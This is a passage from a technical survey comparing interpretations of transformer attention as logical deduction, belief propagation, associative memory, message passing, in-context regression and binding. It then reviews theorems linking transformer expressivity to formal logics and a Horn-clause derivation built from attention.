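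The bool operator works on one token at a time. In a transformer, the feed-forward layer fills this role, and FOLNet uses an ordinary feed-forward layer for it too. The mu and prod operators generalise a common way of encoding the distance between two tokens in a transformer, but a standard transformer has nothing like the trans operator. FOLNet also keeps a vector for every pair of tokens and updates it from layer to layer, whereas a transformer computes its attention scores, uses them once and discards them. In Chen's terms, the transformer is a single-branch version of FOLNet, with a branch for properties but none for relations.

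Softmax, the step from scores to weights, doesn't fit the logit reading very well, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose Ann's scores for Ann, Bob and Cat are logits of "is a parent of Ann". Scores of (0, 2, 0) make Bob a likely parent, while scores of (−6, −4, −6) mean that probably none of the three is, with Bob's probability at 0.02. Softmax gives Bob a weight of 0.79 in both cases. The weights show which token fits best, but a rule about parents would also need to handle the case where no token fits.

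### What has to change to get attention

Attention applies no function to its weighted sum, so to match it, Chen has to drop ln(1 + 2e^z). Chen justifies this by replacing "if" with "if and only if", which gives the conclusion the same probability as the conditions and makes u equal to z. FOLNet's own operators also drop the function.

This changes the logic considerably. "If x is the father of y, then x is a parent of y" is a good rule, but with "if and only if" it implies that mothers aren't parents. To fix this, we would have to define a parent as a father or a mother, but Chen's weighted sum contains only "and". In the original derivation, Kv only evaluates the conditions, and the function that follows draws the conclusion. Attention keeps the evaluation but omits the step that draws the conclusion, which is what made the derivation modus ponens.

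The feed-forward layer is a closer match. Its matrices can have negative entries, and if the constant it adds is ln 2 (about 0.69), its first half is Chen's approximate version of the full rule. But it can apply a rule only to premises that attention has already brought to the token it is processing. This is the usual division of labour between attention and the feed-forward layer, as Shin and Matzinger describe it.

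Negation is another difference, because a negative entry in K means that the rule uses a premise in negated form, but softmax weights can't be negative. The value matrix can flip the sign of a feature, so that a head collects "is not a doctor" instead of "is a doctor", but it applies the same flip to every token. So a single head can't easily combine "Bob is a doctor" with "Cat is not a doctor", although two heads could, or a feed-forward layer after them.

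Softmax weights also sum to one. In Chen's derivation, each k is the chance that a premise belongs to the rule, if we leave negation aside, so the rule has one premise on average. If attention is spread over several tokens, the network is averaging over rules as much as combining premises. Attention fits the derivation best when it is sharp, but then the rule has exactly one premise, so the approximation for "and" is exact and there is nothing to conjoin.

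### "And" in one paper, "or" in the other

The Join-Chain and FOLNet papers interpret the same sum over tokens in opposite ways, although Jianshu Chen is an author of both. In the Join-Chain paper, Zhang and colleagues read multiplication as "and" and the sum as "or". In the FOLNet paper, Chen writes that "the conjunction operation is over the a-dimension", so the sum is an "and".

Chen's examples still mostly behave like "there exists". Suppose Omar has two children, Paul and Sam, and only Paul is a parent of Rita. Omar is Rita's grandfather, because one suitable child is enough. If the trans operator joined its premises with "and" over Omar's children, the conclusion would fail because Sam isn't Rita's parent. With weights of one half each and logits of 2 for Paul and −2 for Sam, the operator gives 0.50, while "or" would give 0.90 and "and" 0.10. The problem doesn't appear in the citizenship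 example because people are born in only one country, and "and" and "or" are equivalent for a single premise.

A weighted sum of logits is neither an "and" nor an "or", so the two readings can't both be right in their own settings, even though the Join-Chain paper adds probabilities and the FOLNet paper adds logits. If we negate both premises of an "and" and then negate the result, we get an "or". For example, denying that Bob and Cat are both non-doctors means saying that at least one of them is a doctor. Negating a logit flips its sign, and if we flip the sign of every premise in a weighted sum and then flip the sign of the result, we get the same sum back. So if the sum were an "and", it would also have to be an "or". A weighted vote, unlike an "and" or an "or", stays the same under these negations.

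The threshold applied after a sum determines whether it acts as AND or OR. Lowe and colleagues give the simplest case, with premises that are 0 or 1. If the network adds two premises and subtracts 1.5, the result is positive only if both are true. If it subtracts 0.5 instead, one true premise is enough. Likewise, if an attention head returns 0.47 for one doctor parent and 0.94 for two, a later threshold of 0.3 tests for "some parent" and a threshold of 0.7 tests for "both parents", without any change to the head.

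*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) divides the layer differently, describing attention as the "and" gate and the feed-forward layer as the "or" gate. Each head in its construction attends to exactly one token and copies a single number. To update the belief that Jack and Jill are dating, one head fetches the belief that Jack likes Jill (0.8) and another the belief that Jill likes Jack (0.4). Both numbers end up in the same vector, which the paper counts as the conjunction. The "and" therefore comes from having several heads, and no head adds up premises. One could object that two numbers side by side are only the inputs to an "and", and that something still has to combine them.

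*Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026) sketches a reading in which the keys stand for rules, the queries determine how far each rule applies, and the values are the facts that the rules yield. Softmax is then a soft way of choosing which rule to use. The values are conclusions in this reading, whereas in Chen's version they are premises. The paper presents this as a starting point and calls a logical explanation of transformers an open challenge. A related paper, *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction* (August 2026), still lists a proof-based account of transformers as future work.

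Each of these readings works under some conditions, so none of this refutes the notational claim. But a formula that can be read as "and" as easily as "or" gives little reason to think that transformers compute either. If one token gets nearly all the weight, the sum, the "and" and the "or" all return what that token's value encodes. A head of this kind can carry out an inference with one condition about one other token, such as the one about citizenship. For inferences with more conditions, the network needs several heads or layers and a function with a threshold.

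### Rules between neurons

All of these readings treat attention as an operation on tokens. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) instead look for modus ponens between neurons. Each neuron in their model is one entry of a very long vector and stands for a fact. For each pair of neurons i and j, a number σ(i, j) gives the strength of the rule "if i, then j". If neuron i has activity X(i), it adds X(i) × σ(i, j) to the belief in j.

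The strengths change while the model reads. When activity in one neuron leads to activity in another, the connection between them grows, a process neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. The model also has fixed connections, which it learns in training. It therefore has rules from both its training data and the text it is reading.

Attention without softmax can be read as applying rules if we change the order of multiplication. Suppose an earlier token has an activity of 1 for "thunder" in its key and 0.5 for "rain" in its value, and the current token has 0.8 for "thunder" in its query. The usual order is to multiply the key by the query, which gives a weight of 0.8, and then multiply the weight by the value, which adds 0.4 to "rain". We get the same result if we multiply the earlier token's key and value first. This gives a rule from "thunder" to "rain" with a strength of 0.5, which the current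 token applies with 0.8 to add 0.4. Adding up the rules from all earlier tokens gives a table of rules between neurons, and we can compute the output from this table without going back to the individual tokens. This doesn't work with softmax, because each token's weight depends on the scores of all the others.

The reading relies on linear attention, which has no softmax, and the architecture differs from a standard transformer in other ways too. Its keys and queries are the same vector, with one entry per neuron. In a model with 25 million parameters, that vector has 32,768 entries, whereas each head of the original transformer compared vectors of 64. The neurons' activities are never negative, and about 95% of them are zero at any time, which makes it easier to think of them as strengths of belief. All layers share the same weights. The version that Kosowski and colleagues trained stores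 a compressed form of the table of rules, which in full would have about a billion entries for each layer. With 10 million to 1 billion parameters, it performed about as well as GPT-2-type transformers on language and translation tasks.

Kosowski and colleagues state the correspondence informally, leaving out the layers, and they leave open how far their rules amount to programming in logic. They treat σ(i, j) as a bias that makes the model more likely to consider the step from i to j next, not as a truth value. This reading avoids the dispute about "and" and "or", since the contributions to a neuron add up as support for it. But it also loses most of the appeal of deduction, because nothing guarantees that a well-supported conclusion follows from the premises.

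People can interpret some entries in the table. In a model trained on translations of European Parliament debates, the value of one entry rises when a text mentions a currency, in English or French. One comparison used 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. When every sentence in one group is paired with every sentence in the other, the currency sentence has the higher value in about 95% of the pairs. That is good evidence that a single connection can track a topic. It doesn't yet show that the connection acts as a rule, because its value could rise with every mention of money without leading the model to any conclusion. To test for a rule, one would have to change the entry and see whether the model stops drawing a particular inference.

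## Other mathematical readings of the same computation

Several formalisms besides logic lead to the attention formula, including probability theory, models of memory, graph neural networks and statistical regression. Each gives the queries, keys and values a different role and leads to predictions that don't follow from reading attention as a step of deduction.

### Belief propagation

Belief propagation is a method for calculating the probability of each of many connected statements. It starts from a factor graph, in which tables of non-negative numbers link the statements. The rule "if it rains, the street is wet" becomes a table with four entries, one for each combination of true and false. The entry for rain and a dry street is 0, and the other three are 1. Dividing each entry by their total gives probabilities, so the rule alone gives rain a probability of 1/3 and a wet street 2/3.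 If rain is certain, the probability of a wet street is 1. In a larger graph, the method repeatedly updates the belief in each statement by combining messages from its neighbours. If the graph has no loops, the final beliefs are the exact probabilities.

In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Greg Coppola maps one round of this process onto one transformer layer. Each token stands for a node in the graph. Attention does the collecting, with one head for each neighbour. The feed-forward layer then combines two beliefs m₀ and m₁ into

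m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁))

which amounts to adding their logits. In the example of Jack and Jill, the beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 give a belief of 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73 that they are dating. An "and" of two independent statements would give 0.32.

In the most general theorem, Coppola proves that any transformer whose feed-forward layers use the sigmoid, the function that turns logits into probabilities, performs a weighted form of belief propagation on some graph, whatever its weights. Coppola defines the graph's edges by the attention weights and its tables by the feed-forward weights, and so calls the proof "definitional". Coppola responds to the charge of triviality by arguing that the match is informative because nobody designed transformers as belief propagation. But the theorem applies equally to random and trained weights, so it can't explain why training makes transformers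 good at reasoning. The mapping also requires the feed-forward layer to take the logit of each belief before adding, which ordinary feed-forward layers don't do.

Coppola also trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 random graphs, each with two statements and one table. On 2,000 new graphs, its probabilities were off by less than 0.001 on average. The task is easy, though, because the network only had to learn a ratio of sums from the table. If the entries are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the first statement is true in the last two cases, its probability is the sum of those two entries, 1.4, divided by the total, 2, or 0.7. The update formula above can't produce this ratio, because it takes only beliefs as input. Both beliefs start at 0.5, and combining them gives 0.5 whatever the table contains. So the network must have learned some other calculation. Coppola reports the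 network's outputs but not its weights, and acknowledges that a network with ReLU, like this one, may reach the right answers by a different internal computation. Another 500 trials, on graphs with loops, tested belief propagation itself, without a transformer.

The paper predicts what the weights should look like in a model that reasons over structured knowledge. In a head that fetches a belief, the query and key matrices should each pick out a single entry of the token's vector, such as an index number. The value matrix should move a single entry, the belief, elsewhere, and the feed-forward layer should add the two logits with equal weight. The part about queries and keys can't be quite right. If three tokens have the indices 0, 0.5 and 1, and the head has to find 0.5, the scores are the products 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last token gets the most attention. With one number per token, a head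 can only select the highest or lowest index. Two numbers are enough, for instance if the indices are points on a circle.

Belief propagation still makes a weaker prediction, that the scores depend on which nodes the tokens stand for and not on how probable those nodes are. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) gives a different construction, which carries out belief propagation on a tree with one transformer layer per level. Its attention scores also ignore probability, since they encode only positions. By contrast, the head that tests almost exactly for "some parent of Ann is a doctor" works only because being a doctor raises a token's score. So if researchers changed the evidence that Bob is a doctor, the attention weights should stay the same under belief propagation but change under that version of the logical reading.

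Belief propagation also uses evidence about a rule's conclusion to update the probability of its premise. In the table above, observing a wet street raises the probability of rain from 1/3 to 1/2, whereas forward chaining derives nothing about rain from a wet street.

According to *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, small transformers that learn to predict random processes with a hidden state carry out a partial, parallel form of Bayesian updating in their first attention layer. This is some evidence for probabilistic readings in general, but weaker evidence for Coppola's mapping, because tracking a hidden state is a different task from applying rules.

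*Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (Fu, 2026) derives attention from another variant of belief propagation, which gives its parts different meanings. Each token stores the most probable value of a hidden variable. Fu approximates each incoming message by a bell curve whose peak is the sender's value vector and whose precision (the inverse of its variance) is e raised to the attention score. The product of these bell curves is also a bell curve, and its peak is the average of their peaks, weighted by precision. This average is the attention formula, including softmax. The derivation requires that only pairs of variables interact directly and that each bell curve is equally narrow in all directions.

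In Coppola's mapping, attention fetches beliefs for the feed-forward layer to combine, while in Fu's, attention combines them itself. In ordinary belief propagation, a message to a node leaves out whatever came from that node, so that its evidence isn't counted twice. Neither mapping deals with this. A token's value vector can't leave out different information for each recipient, because every recipient gets the same vector.

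### Retrieval from an associative memory

A Hopfield network stores patterns, which are vectors, and recovers the closest one from a noisy or incomplete version. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, developed a version for patterns made of arbitrary real numbers. If X is a matrix with the stored patterns as its columns and ξ is the current state, the network updates the state to

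X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

where β controls how sharp the recall is. With β set to 1/√d, this is attention with ξ as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values.

Suppose the memory contains (2, 0) and (0, 2), β is 1, and the state is (1.5, 0.5). The scores are 3 and 1, softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the new state is (1.76, 0.24). A second update gives (1.91, 0.09), and further updates settle near (1.96, 0.04), close to the first pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that each update lowers a quantity called energy, and that the error after a single update shrinks exponentially as the patterns become easier to tell apart. If several patterns are similar to each other and different from the rest, the state settles on an average of that group, as happened when both of Ann's parents got a weight of 0.47. This averaging is normal for this kind of memory, although it is a problem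 for "there exists".

The match depends on keys and values being the same vectors. A transformer computes them with separate matrices, so a head's output needn't resemble any of the keys it compared with the query. Two later papers, *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) and *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025), therefore limit the exact match to a single head whose query, key and value matrices leave the vectors unchanged. A transformer also applies each head only once before moving to a layer with different weights, so the theorems about repeated updates don't carry over directly.

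Researchers could test this reading by using a head's output as its next query. Suppose a head takes Omar as its query and returns his child Paul. If the head is a memory, Paul is now close to a stored pattern, so a second pass should return Paul again. If the head applies the relation "is the father of", the second pass should return Paul's child Rita.

### Messages between tokens

In a graph neural network, each node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them and updates its own vector. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) shows that a transformer layer follows the same three steps on a graph that connects every token to every other. The message from Bob to Ann is Bob's value vector times Ann's attention weight for Bob, and the feed-forward layer performs the update. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states this as a theorem about the standard encoder layer. A mask that hides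 later tokens removes some of the graph's connections.

In the usual definition, a message depends only on the two nodes involved, but softmax makes Bob's weight depend on Cat's score as well. The identity becomes exact if each token sends two things, e raised to its score and that same number times its value vector. Ann adds up each kind separately and divides the second total by the first.

The message-passing reading is exact because it assumes so little. Almost any network in which tokens exchange information and then update themselves counts as message passing, including one built to perform logical deduction. Schönherr and Lutz's results on averages and fractions are about such graph networks, so one can ask logical questions within this framework.

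*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) predicts that a trained transformer will give token j a high weight in token i's average exactly when the task's underlying graph should have a strong connection from j to i. To separate this graph reading from the logical one, researchers could train the same network on two tasks with the same graph: detecting whether any neighbour has a fault, and computing the neighbours' average temperature. The attention weights should look alike in both tasks if attention just recovers the graph. If it searches for witnesses, the weights should concentrate on faulty neighbours in the first task and spread evenly in the second.

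### Learning from examples in the text

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that attention without softmax can do this by imitating gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors.

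Suppose the examples (x, y) are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict y for x = 3. A model y = wx that starts at w = 0 predicts 0 for both examples, so it is too low by 2 and 4. Gradient descent multiplies each error by its x, adds the results (2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10) and moves w by a fraction of that sum. If the fraction is 0.2, w becomes 2 and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. A linear attention head gets the same answer without computing w. Its keys are the x's, its values are the y's, and its query is 3. Each attention weight is 0.2 × key × query, which gives 0.6 and 1.2, so the output is 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 = 6.

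The match would not hold with softmax, because positive weights that sum to one can only produce an output between 2 and 4. A head with softmax corresponds to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that averages the known answers and gives more weight to examples similar to the new case. Von Oswald and colleagues also prove that placing a feed-forward layer before linear attention gives kernel regression, which transforms the inputs so that it can fit curves as well as straight lines.

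This reading has the most direct support from trained weights. The researchers trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems with ten examples each. Apart from a scaling factor, the learned weights matched those they had derived by hand, and averaging the two sets gave a network that performed equally well. Multi-layer networks did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. The agreement was weaker with softmax.

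The construction also needs each example's x and y in one token. When the researchers put them in alternating tokens, a two-layer network apparently copied each y into the token containing its x and then took one step of gradient descent. They could train this network only when its first layer used softmax.

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticizes the theory for relying on linear attention, regression tasks and a special token format. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) expresses doubt that plain self-attention is suited to in-context learning on general tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

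Repetition would be a simple way to distinguish regression from deduction. Repeating a fact in a text shouldn't change what can be deduced from the text, but a repeated example counts twice in regression. If the example with 2 and 4 appears a second time, the head above predicts 10.8 instead of 6.

### Binding values to roles

*Attention as Binding* (2025), a review, compares attention to vector symbolic architectures, which store structured information in long vectors. To record that Bob is Ann's father and Cat is her mother, such a system multiplies the vector for "father" by Bob's vector and the vector for "mother" by Cat's, then adds the two products. Undoing the multiplication by "father" returns Bob's vector with some noise. In the review's interpretation, queries and keys represent roles, values represent what fills those roles, and the attention weights retrieve the right filler.

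The review describes this correspondence as approximate. A standard attention layer keeps each token's key and value separate instead of multiplying them into one stored vector, although linear attention allows something similar, as the table of rules in Kosowski and colleagues' model shows. Binding also conflicts less with the logic reading than the other readings do. The grandfather rule works only if the network keeps track of who z is, and binding would be a way to do that. But binding doesn't include inference, so a head that only binds should work just as well on arbitrary pairs that support no inference, such as names and telephone numbers.

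### One number with many meanings

In the first example, Ann's head gave Bob a weight of 0.79, and its output was also 0.79 because only Bob had the feature. If that feature is being a doctor, these numbers have the following meanings under each reading.

| Reading | Bob's weight of 0.79 | The output of 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical join | how far Bob counts as Ann's parent | how true it is that some parent of Ann is a doctor |
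| Belief propagation, after Coppola | how sharply the head selects Bob | an imperfect copy of the belief about Bob |
| Belief propagation, after Fu | Bob's share of the total precision | the most probable value of Ann's hidden variable |
| Associative memory | how well Bob matches the query | a recalled pattern that is mostly Bob's |
| Message passing | the strength of the connection from Bob to Ann | the sum of the messages to Ann |
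| Kernel smoothing | how similar Bob is to Ann, relative to the others | an estimate of whether Ann is a doctor |
| Binding | how well Bob's role fits the query | the filler of that role, with noise |

The arithmetic doesn't favour one row over another. Any calculation that adds up contributions from several sources in proportion to their relevance produces a weighted sum of products, and logic, statistics and models of memory all need such calculations. Domingos writes kernel machines and graphical models in the same kind of equation as Datalog rules. Because the formula is so versatile, it is unsurprising that someone found a logical reading of it.

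Message passing and kernel smoothing fit a softmax head most closely, since they require no change to it. Associative memory requires keys and values to coincide, gradient descent requires removing softmax, and the logical reading, "there exists", requires a step function after the sum. But closeness of fit is a poor way to choose between formalisms, because message passing fits so well only by ruling out almost nothing.

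### Could several readings be right at once?

Defenders of the logical reading can accept all of this and still hold that the readings are compatible. Belief propagation, for example, generalises deduction. If rain is certain, the rain table makes a wet street certain, which is modus ponens. Coppola calls classical Boolean logic the limiting case of the paper's algebra as beliefs become certain. That holds for factor tables, but not for the update formula alone. If one belief is 1 and the other is 0, the formula gives 0/0, while "and" gives false. Coppola notes this difference and defends it as the right way to handle conflicting evidence.

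The memory and logic readings are also compatible. Poggio and Buchet (2026) argue in *Associative Memories are Turing Complete* that attention and feed-forward layers are theoretically equivalent to the logic gates and working memory of a classical computer. On this view, an attention head could retrieve a premise and the feed-forward layer could apply the rule. "Retrieval" and "deduction" would then describe the same process at different levels.

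This is a good defence of the notational claim, which never required logic to be the only possible reading. It supports the explanatory claim much less. If "retrieval" describes a head just as well, the explanation may be the head's ability to fetch any earlier token by its content, not its resemblance to logic. Joshi attributes part of transformers' success to hardware, because they run as large, dense matrix multiplications, which suit current chips. Graph networks that pass messages only between neighbours are orders of magnitude slower to train at typical sizes.

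Readings that are compatible for the formula can also conflict for a particular trained head. For example, a head that returns Paul again on the second pass isn't moving down a family tree. Different heads in one model may also fit different readings. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens each head in BERT needs to reach 90% of its attention weight. In the lower layers, many heads need more than half of the tokens, so they compute something close to an average of the whole text. In the last layers, most need between 1/32 and 1/8 of the tokens, or 16 to 64 in a text of 512. Heads that need fewer than 1/32 are common in the middle layers and are the best candidates for fetching a single premise.

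## What theorems say transformers can express in logic

Theorists also study what a whole stack of layers can compute, which we can't learn just by interpreting the attention formula. They treat a transformer as a machine that reads a string of symbols and outputs yes or no, then look for a logic whose formulas pick out the same strings. Unlike the Join-Chain theorem, the results below are about the transformer's own arithmetic, usually in a simplified form. Small differences in the simplification lead to different logics.

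### Formulas as tests on strings

Take strings of a's and b's. "Every a comes before every b" is true of aabbb and false of aabab. If a(i) means that the symbol at position i is an a, and ∀ means "for all", the statement is

∀i ∀j (a(i) ∧ b(j) → i < j)

The formula defines a set of strings, namely those of which it is true. An equivalent version uses "there exists" and "not" (written ¬) to deny that any a has a b before it:

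¬∃i (a(i) ∧ ∃j (j < i ∧ b(j)))

This version translates easily into layers. In the first layer, a head checks for every position whether there is an earlier b, and the feed-forward layer combines the answer with the position's own symbol. In the second layer, a head looks for violations anywhere in the string. For aabab, the values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | a | b | a | b |
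| Is there an earlier b? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is this an a with an earlier b? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is no because of the violation at position 4. Formulas of this kind belong to first-order logic with order, where a formula can refer to symbols, compare positions, and use "for all" and "there exists".

### Attention to a single position

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that one type of transformer matches this logic exactly. Each head takes its value from the single highest-scoring position, choosing the leftmost or rightmost if there is a tie. A mask lets each position attend only to positions on one side of it, not to itself, and the model has no other information about position.

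The sets of strings that such transformers can recognise are called star-free. We can build them from single symbols by joining sets, placing strings one after another and taking complements, without unlimited repetition. The set of strings that repeat "ab" any number of times is still star-free, because it consists of all strings of a's and b's that don't start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The set of even-length strings of a's is not star-free, so no transformer of this type can recognise it.

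The proof uses a small programming language with two kinds of operation. An attention operation finds the nearest position that meets a condition and copies a true-or-false value from it, or returns a default if there is no such position. The other operations apply the connectives "and", "or" and "not" to values already at one position. Attention layers carry out the first kind, which plays the role of "there exists", and feed-forward layers carry out the second.

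Attending to one position avoids the averaging problem, but real heads average. Yang, Chiang and Angluin defend their model by noting that trained transformers often focus on very few positions. They also mention parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of some symbol. Some weights let a softmax transformer compute parity, but in practice training doesn't find them, so a model that can't compute it is in one way more realistic.

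If the mask also lets positions attend to themselves, the transformer can no longer detect whether a symbol occurs once or several times in a row, so it can't distinguish ab from aab.

### What rounding does to an average

Suppose a computer stores attention weights to two decimal places, and a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens. Each weight is 0.001, which rounds to zero, so the head outputs a zero vector. A weight must be at least 0.005 to avoid rounding to zero, and since the weights sum to one, at most 200 tokens can have a weight that large.

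Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved that with floating-point numbers of any fixed number of bits, a head can attend to only a limited number of tokens, however long the text is. In an ordinary 16-bit format, a head that attends evenly can cover at most 2²⁶ tokens, about 67 million, which is far more than a typical model reads at once. With 8 bits, the limit is only about 2,000. A theorem about fixed precision can therefore rule out a task that real transformers do well at practical lengths, such as recognising strings with equally many a's and b's.

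Merrill and Sabharwal therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so that doubling the text adds a constant number of bits. They prove that any transformer of this kind has an equivalent formula in first-order logic with majority quantifiers. The new quantifier M means "for at least half of the positions". One formula in this logic is

Mi a(i) ∧ Mj b(j) ∧ ¬∃k ∃l (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

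The first two parts require at least half of the symbols to be a's and at least half to be b's, so there must be equal numbers of each. The third part requires that no b comes before an a. The formula accepts aaaabbbb but rejects aaabbbbb and baaaabbb.

Every log-precision transformer has such a formula, but the theorem doesn't establish the converse, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many formulas have no matching transformer. So the theorem sets an upper limit on what transformers can do but doesn't guarantee any particular ability.

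### Exact results for fixed precision

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies a logic that exactly matches transformers with fixed precision, ordinary softmax attention, a mask that allows each token to attend only to earlier ones, and no position encodings. The logic's only operator for referring to other positions in a text is "at some earlier position". It can express "every a comes before every b", because the negated version above refers only to earlier positions.

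The hard part of the proof is testing whether any earlier token has a property, given that attention vanishes when too many do. For example, in a text that mentions five people, a head that detects earlier doctors might return zero if there is more than one.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a doctor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head finds an earlier doctor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
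| Is a doctor, and the first head found another | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head finds an earlier 1 in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails for persons 4 and 5 because two doctors come before them. The feed-forward layer then marks each doctor for whom the first head found an earlier doctor. The first head stops working once there are too many doctors, so only a few can be marked, and the second head can search for them reliably. Taking the "or" of the two heads gives the right answer for everyone. So even a softmax head with crude arithmetic can help compute an exact "there exists", but only with a second attention layer and feed-forward layers to correct the result.

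This logic is still weak. It corresponds to automata that never return to a state once they have left it. To check whether a string ends in the letter a, an automaton has to switch back and forth between two states as it reads, so the theorem implies that these transformers can't do it for strings of every length. They also can't match brackets nested up to a fixed depth, although the single-position model can. Real models, however, also encode positions, which makes the previous token easy to find.

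Li and Cotterell trained transformers on a range of such languages, and the results agreed with the theory. The transformers were right on 100% of longer strings for every language within the predicted capacity, but they kept making errors on the other languages, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

A transformer can count if it rounds everything except the sums inside attention. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that such transformers are exactly as expressive as C-RASP, a language whose programs can count how many positions so far have a property, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. "There exists" means that a count is at least 1. A program can check whether brackets nested to any depth match by testing that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and that the number of earlier positions where closing brackets outnumbered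 opening ones is 0. Attention can in principle make such comparisons with averages, because the larger of two counts over the same text is also the larger proportion.

The match also holds layer by layer. Transformers with k layers can recognise exactly what C-RASP can with counts nested k deep. The bracket test, for example, has depth 2 because it counts positions where another comparison of counts holds. Adding a layer always extends what transformers can recognise. Strings of alternating blocks, such as aabba, which has three, illustrate this. The predicted limit for a network with k layers is k + 2 blocks. In experiments on generalising to longer strings, one-layer networks were right 100% of the time with three blocks and 22% with four. Two-layer networks got 100% with four and 51% with five. The prediction held less well for ten-layer networks, which should have been able to handle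 twelve blocks but were right only 62% of the time.

Precision also limits how much a head can compare. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs* considers a one-layer transformer with one head whose values are single numbers.

This 2026 paper proves that, for one arrangement of the input, the minimum precision needed to test whether two m-bit strings are identical is m/2 bits, rounded up. Matching a rule's condition with a known fact is the same type of comparison.

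### Blank tokens as working space

The 2023 theorem on log precision left open whether transformers can express everything that majority logic can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that transformers can if we append enough blank tokens to the text. The attention heads in their transformers attend equally to all tokens that tie for the highest score and ignore the rest.

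Each blank token stands for one combination of positions. To test whether some a in aabab has a b before it, we need two variables, i and j, so there are 25 blank tokens, one for each pair of positions. Each blank token uses attention to look up the symbols at its two positions, and its feed-forward layer checks whether position i holds an a, position j holds a b, and j comes before i. This is true only when i is 4 and j is 3.

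The next layer evaluates "there is some j". Each blank token attends equally to the five tokens that share its i, which gives the proportion of them that satisfy the condition. For i = 4, this proportion is 1/5. The network checks whether the proportion exceeds 1/10, half the smallest possible non-zero value, so one witness is enough. To test "for all j", it would use a threshold of 9/10 instead. One more layer evaluates "there is some i" in the same way.

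This resembles the earlier attempt to place a threshold after the average, which failed for teachers with different numbers of pupils. It works here because every average covers the same number of tokens, one for each position in the text. But it needs a lot of padding. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a formula with two variables needs a million blank tokens, and one with three needs a billion.

With majority quantifiers, the construction covers the complexity class TC0. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates can solve, if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length.

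In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that most other modelling choices stop mattering once there is enough padding. Softmax and averaging over ties give the same power, and wider vectors add nothing beyond a minimum size. Precision still matters, because transformers with a fixed number of bits can only do what circuits without majority gates can. The result for softmax allows different weights for each text length, as long as a simple procedure generates them all. It is unclear whether the result would hold with one fixed set of weights.

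| Attention | Precision | Other assumptions | Logic | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position | unlimited | strict mask, no position encodings | first-order with order | exact |
| Softmax | fixed | strict mask, no position encodings | "at some earlier position" | exact |
| Softmax | fixed except for the sums in attention | mask, no position encodings | counting (C-RASP) | exact |
| Softmax | logarithmic | none on padding | first-order with majority | upper limit |
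| Average over ties | logarithmic | polynomial padding | first-order with majority | exact |

### A logic program in the attention formula

All these formulas describe strings. Phan and Yamamoto instead use attention to run a derivation. Their programs consist of Horn clauses without variables, such as

- p if q and r
- q if s
- r if s and t
- s if u
- t and u are true

To prove p, we work backwards from the goal. We replace p with its conditions q and r, replace those with s and t, and continue until only "true" is left.

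In the construction, the query has a 1 for each current goal and a 0 for everything else. Each key represents a rule's conclusion, and the corresponding value represents that rule's conditions. Attention uses hardmax, which divides the weight equally among the best matches, so it selects the rules whose conclusions are current goals. A step function in the feed-forward layer then turns every positive number into 1.

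In the first layer, the goal is p, so attention selects the first rule and returns 1 for both q and r. In the second layer, the rules for q and r each get a weight of ½. Both have s as a condition, so s receives ½ + ½ = 1, while t receives ½. The step function sets both to 1, so the new goals are s and t. The third layer returns ½ for u and ½ for "true", and the step function again sets both to 1. After the fourth layer, only "true" is left, so the proof has succeeded.

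So attention finds the applicable rules and collects their conditions, and the feed-forward layer turns the fractions back into truth values and merges duplicates. The goals are all on one list, and the proof succeeds only if every goal disappears, so no part of the network computes an "and".

The construction requires each symbol to be the conclusion of at most one rule. If p had a second rule, attention would select both rules and the next list would contain the conditions of both, so the network would have to prove both sets of conditions when either is enough. The rules are also fixed in the key and value matrices from the start, whereas a language model would have to work them out from the text.

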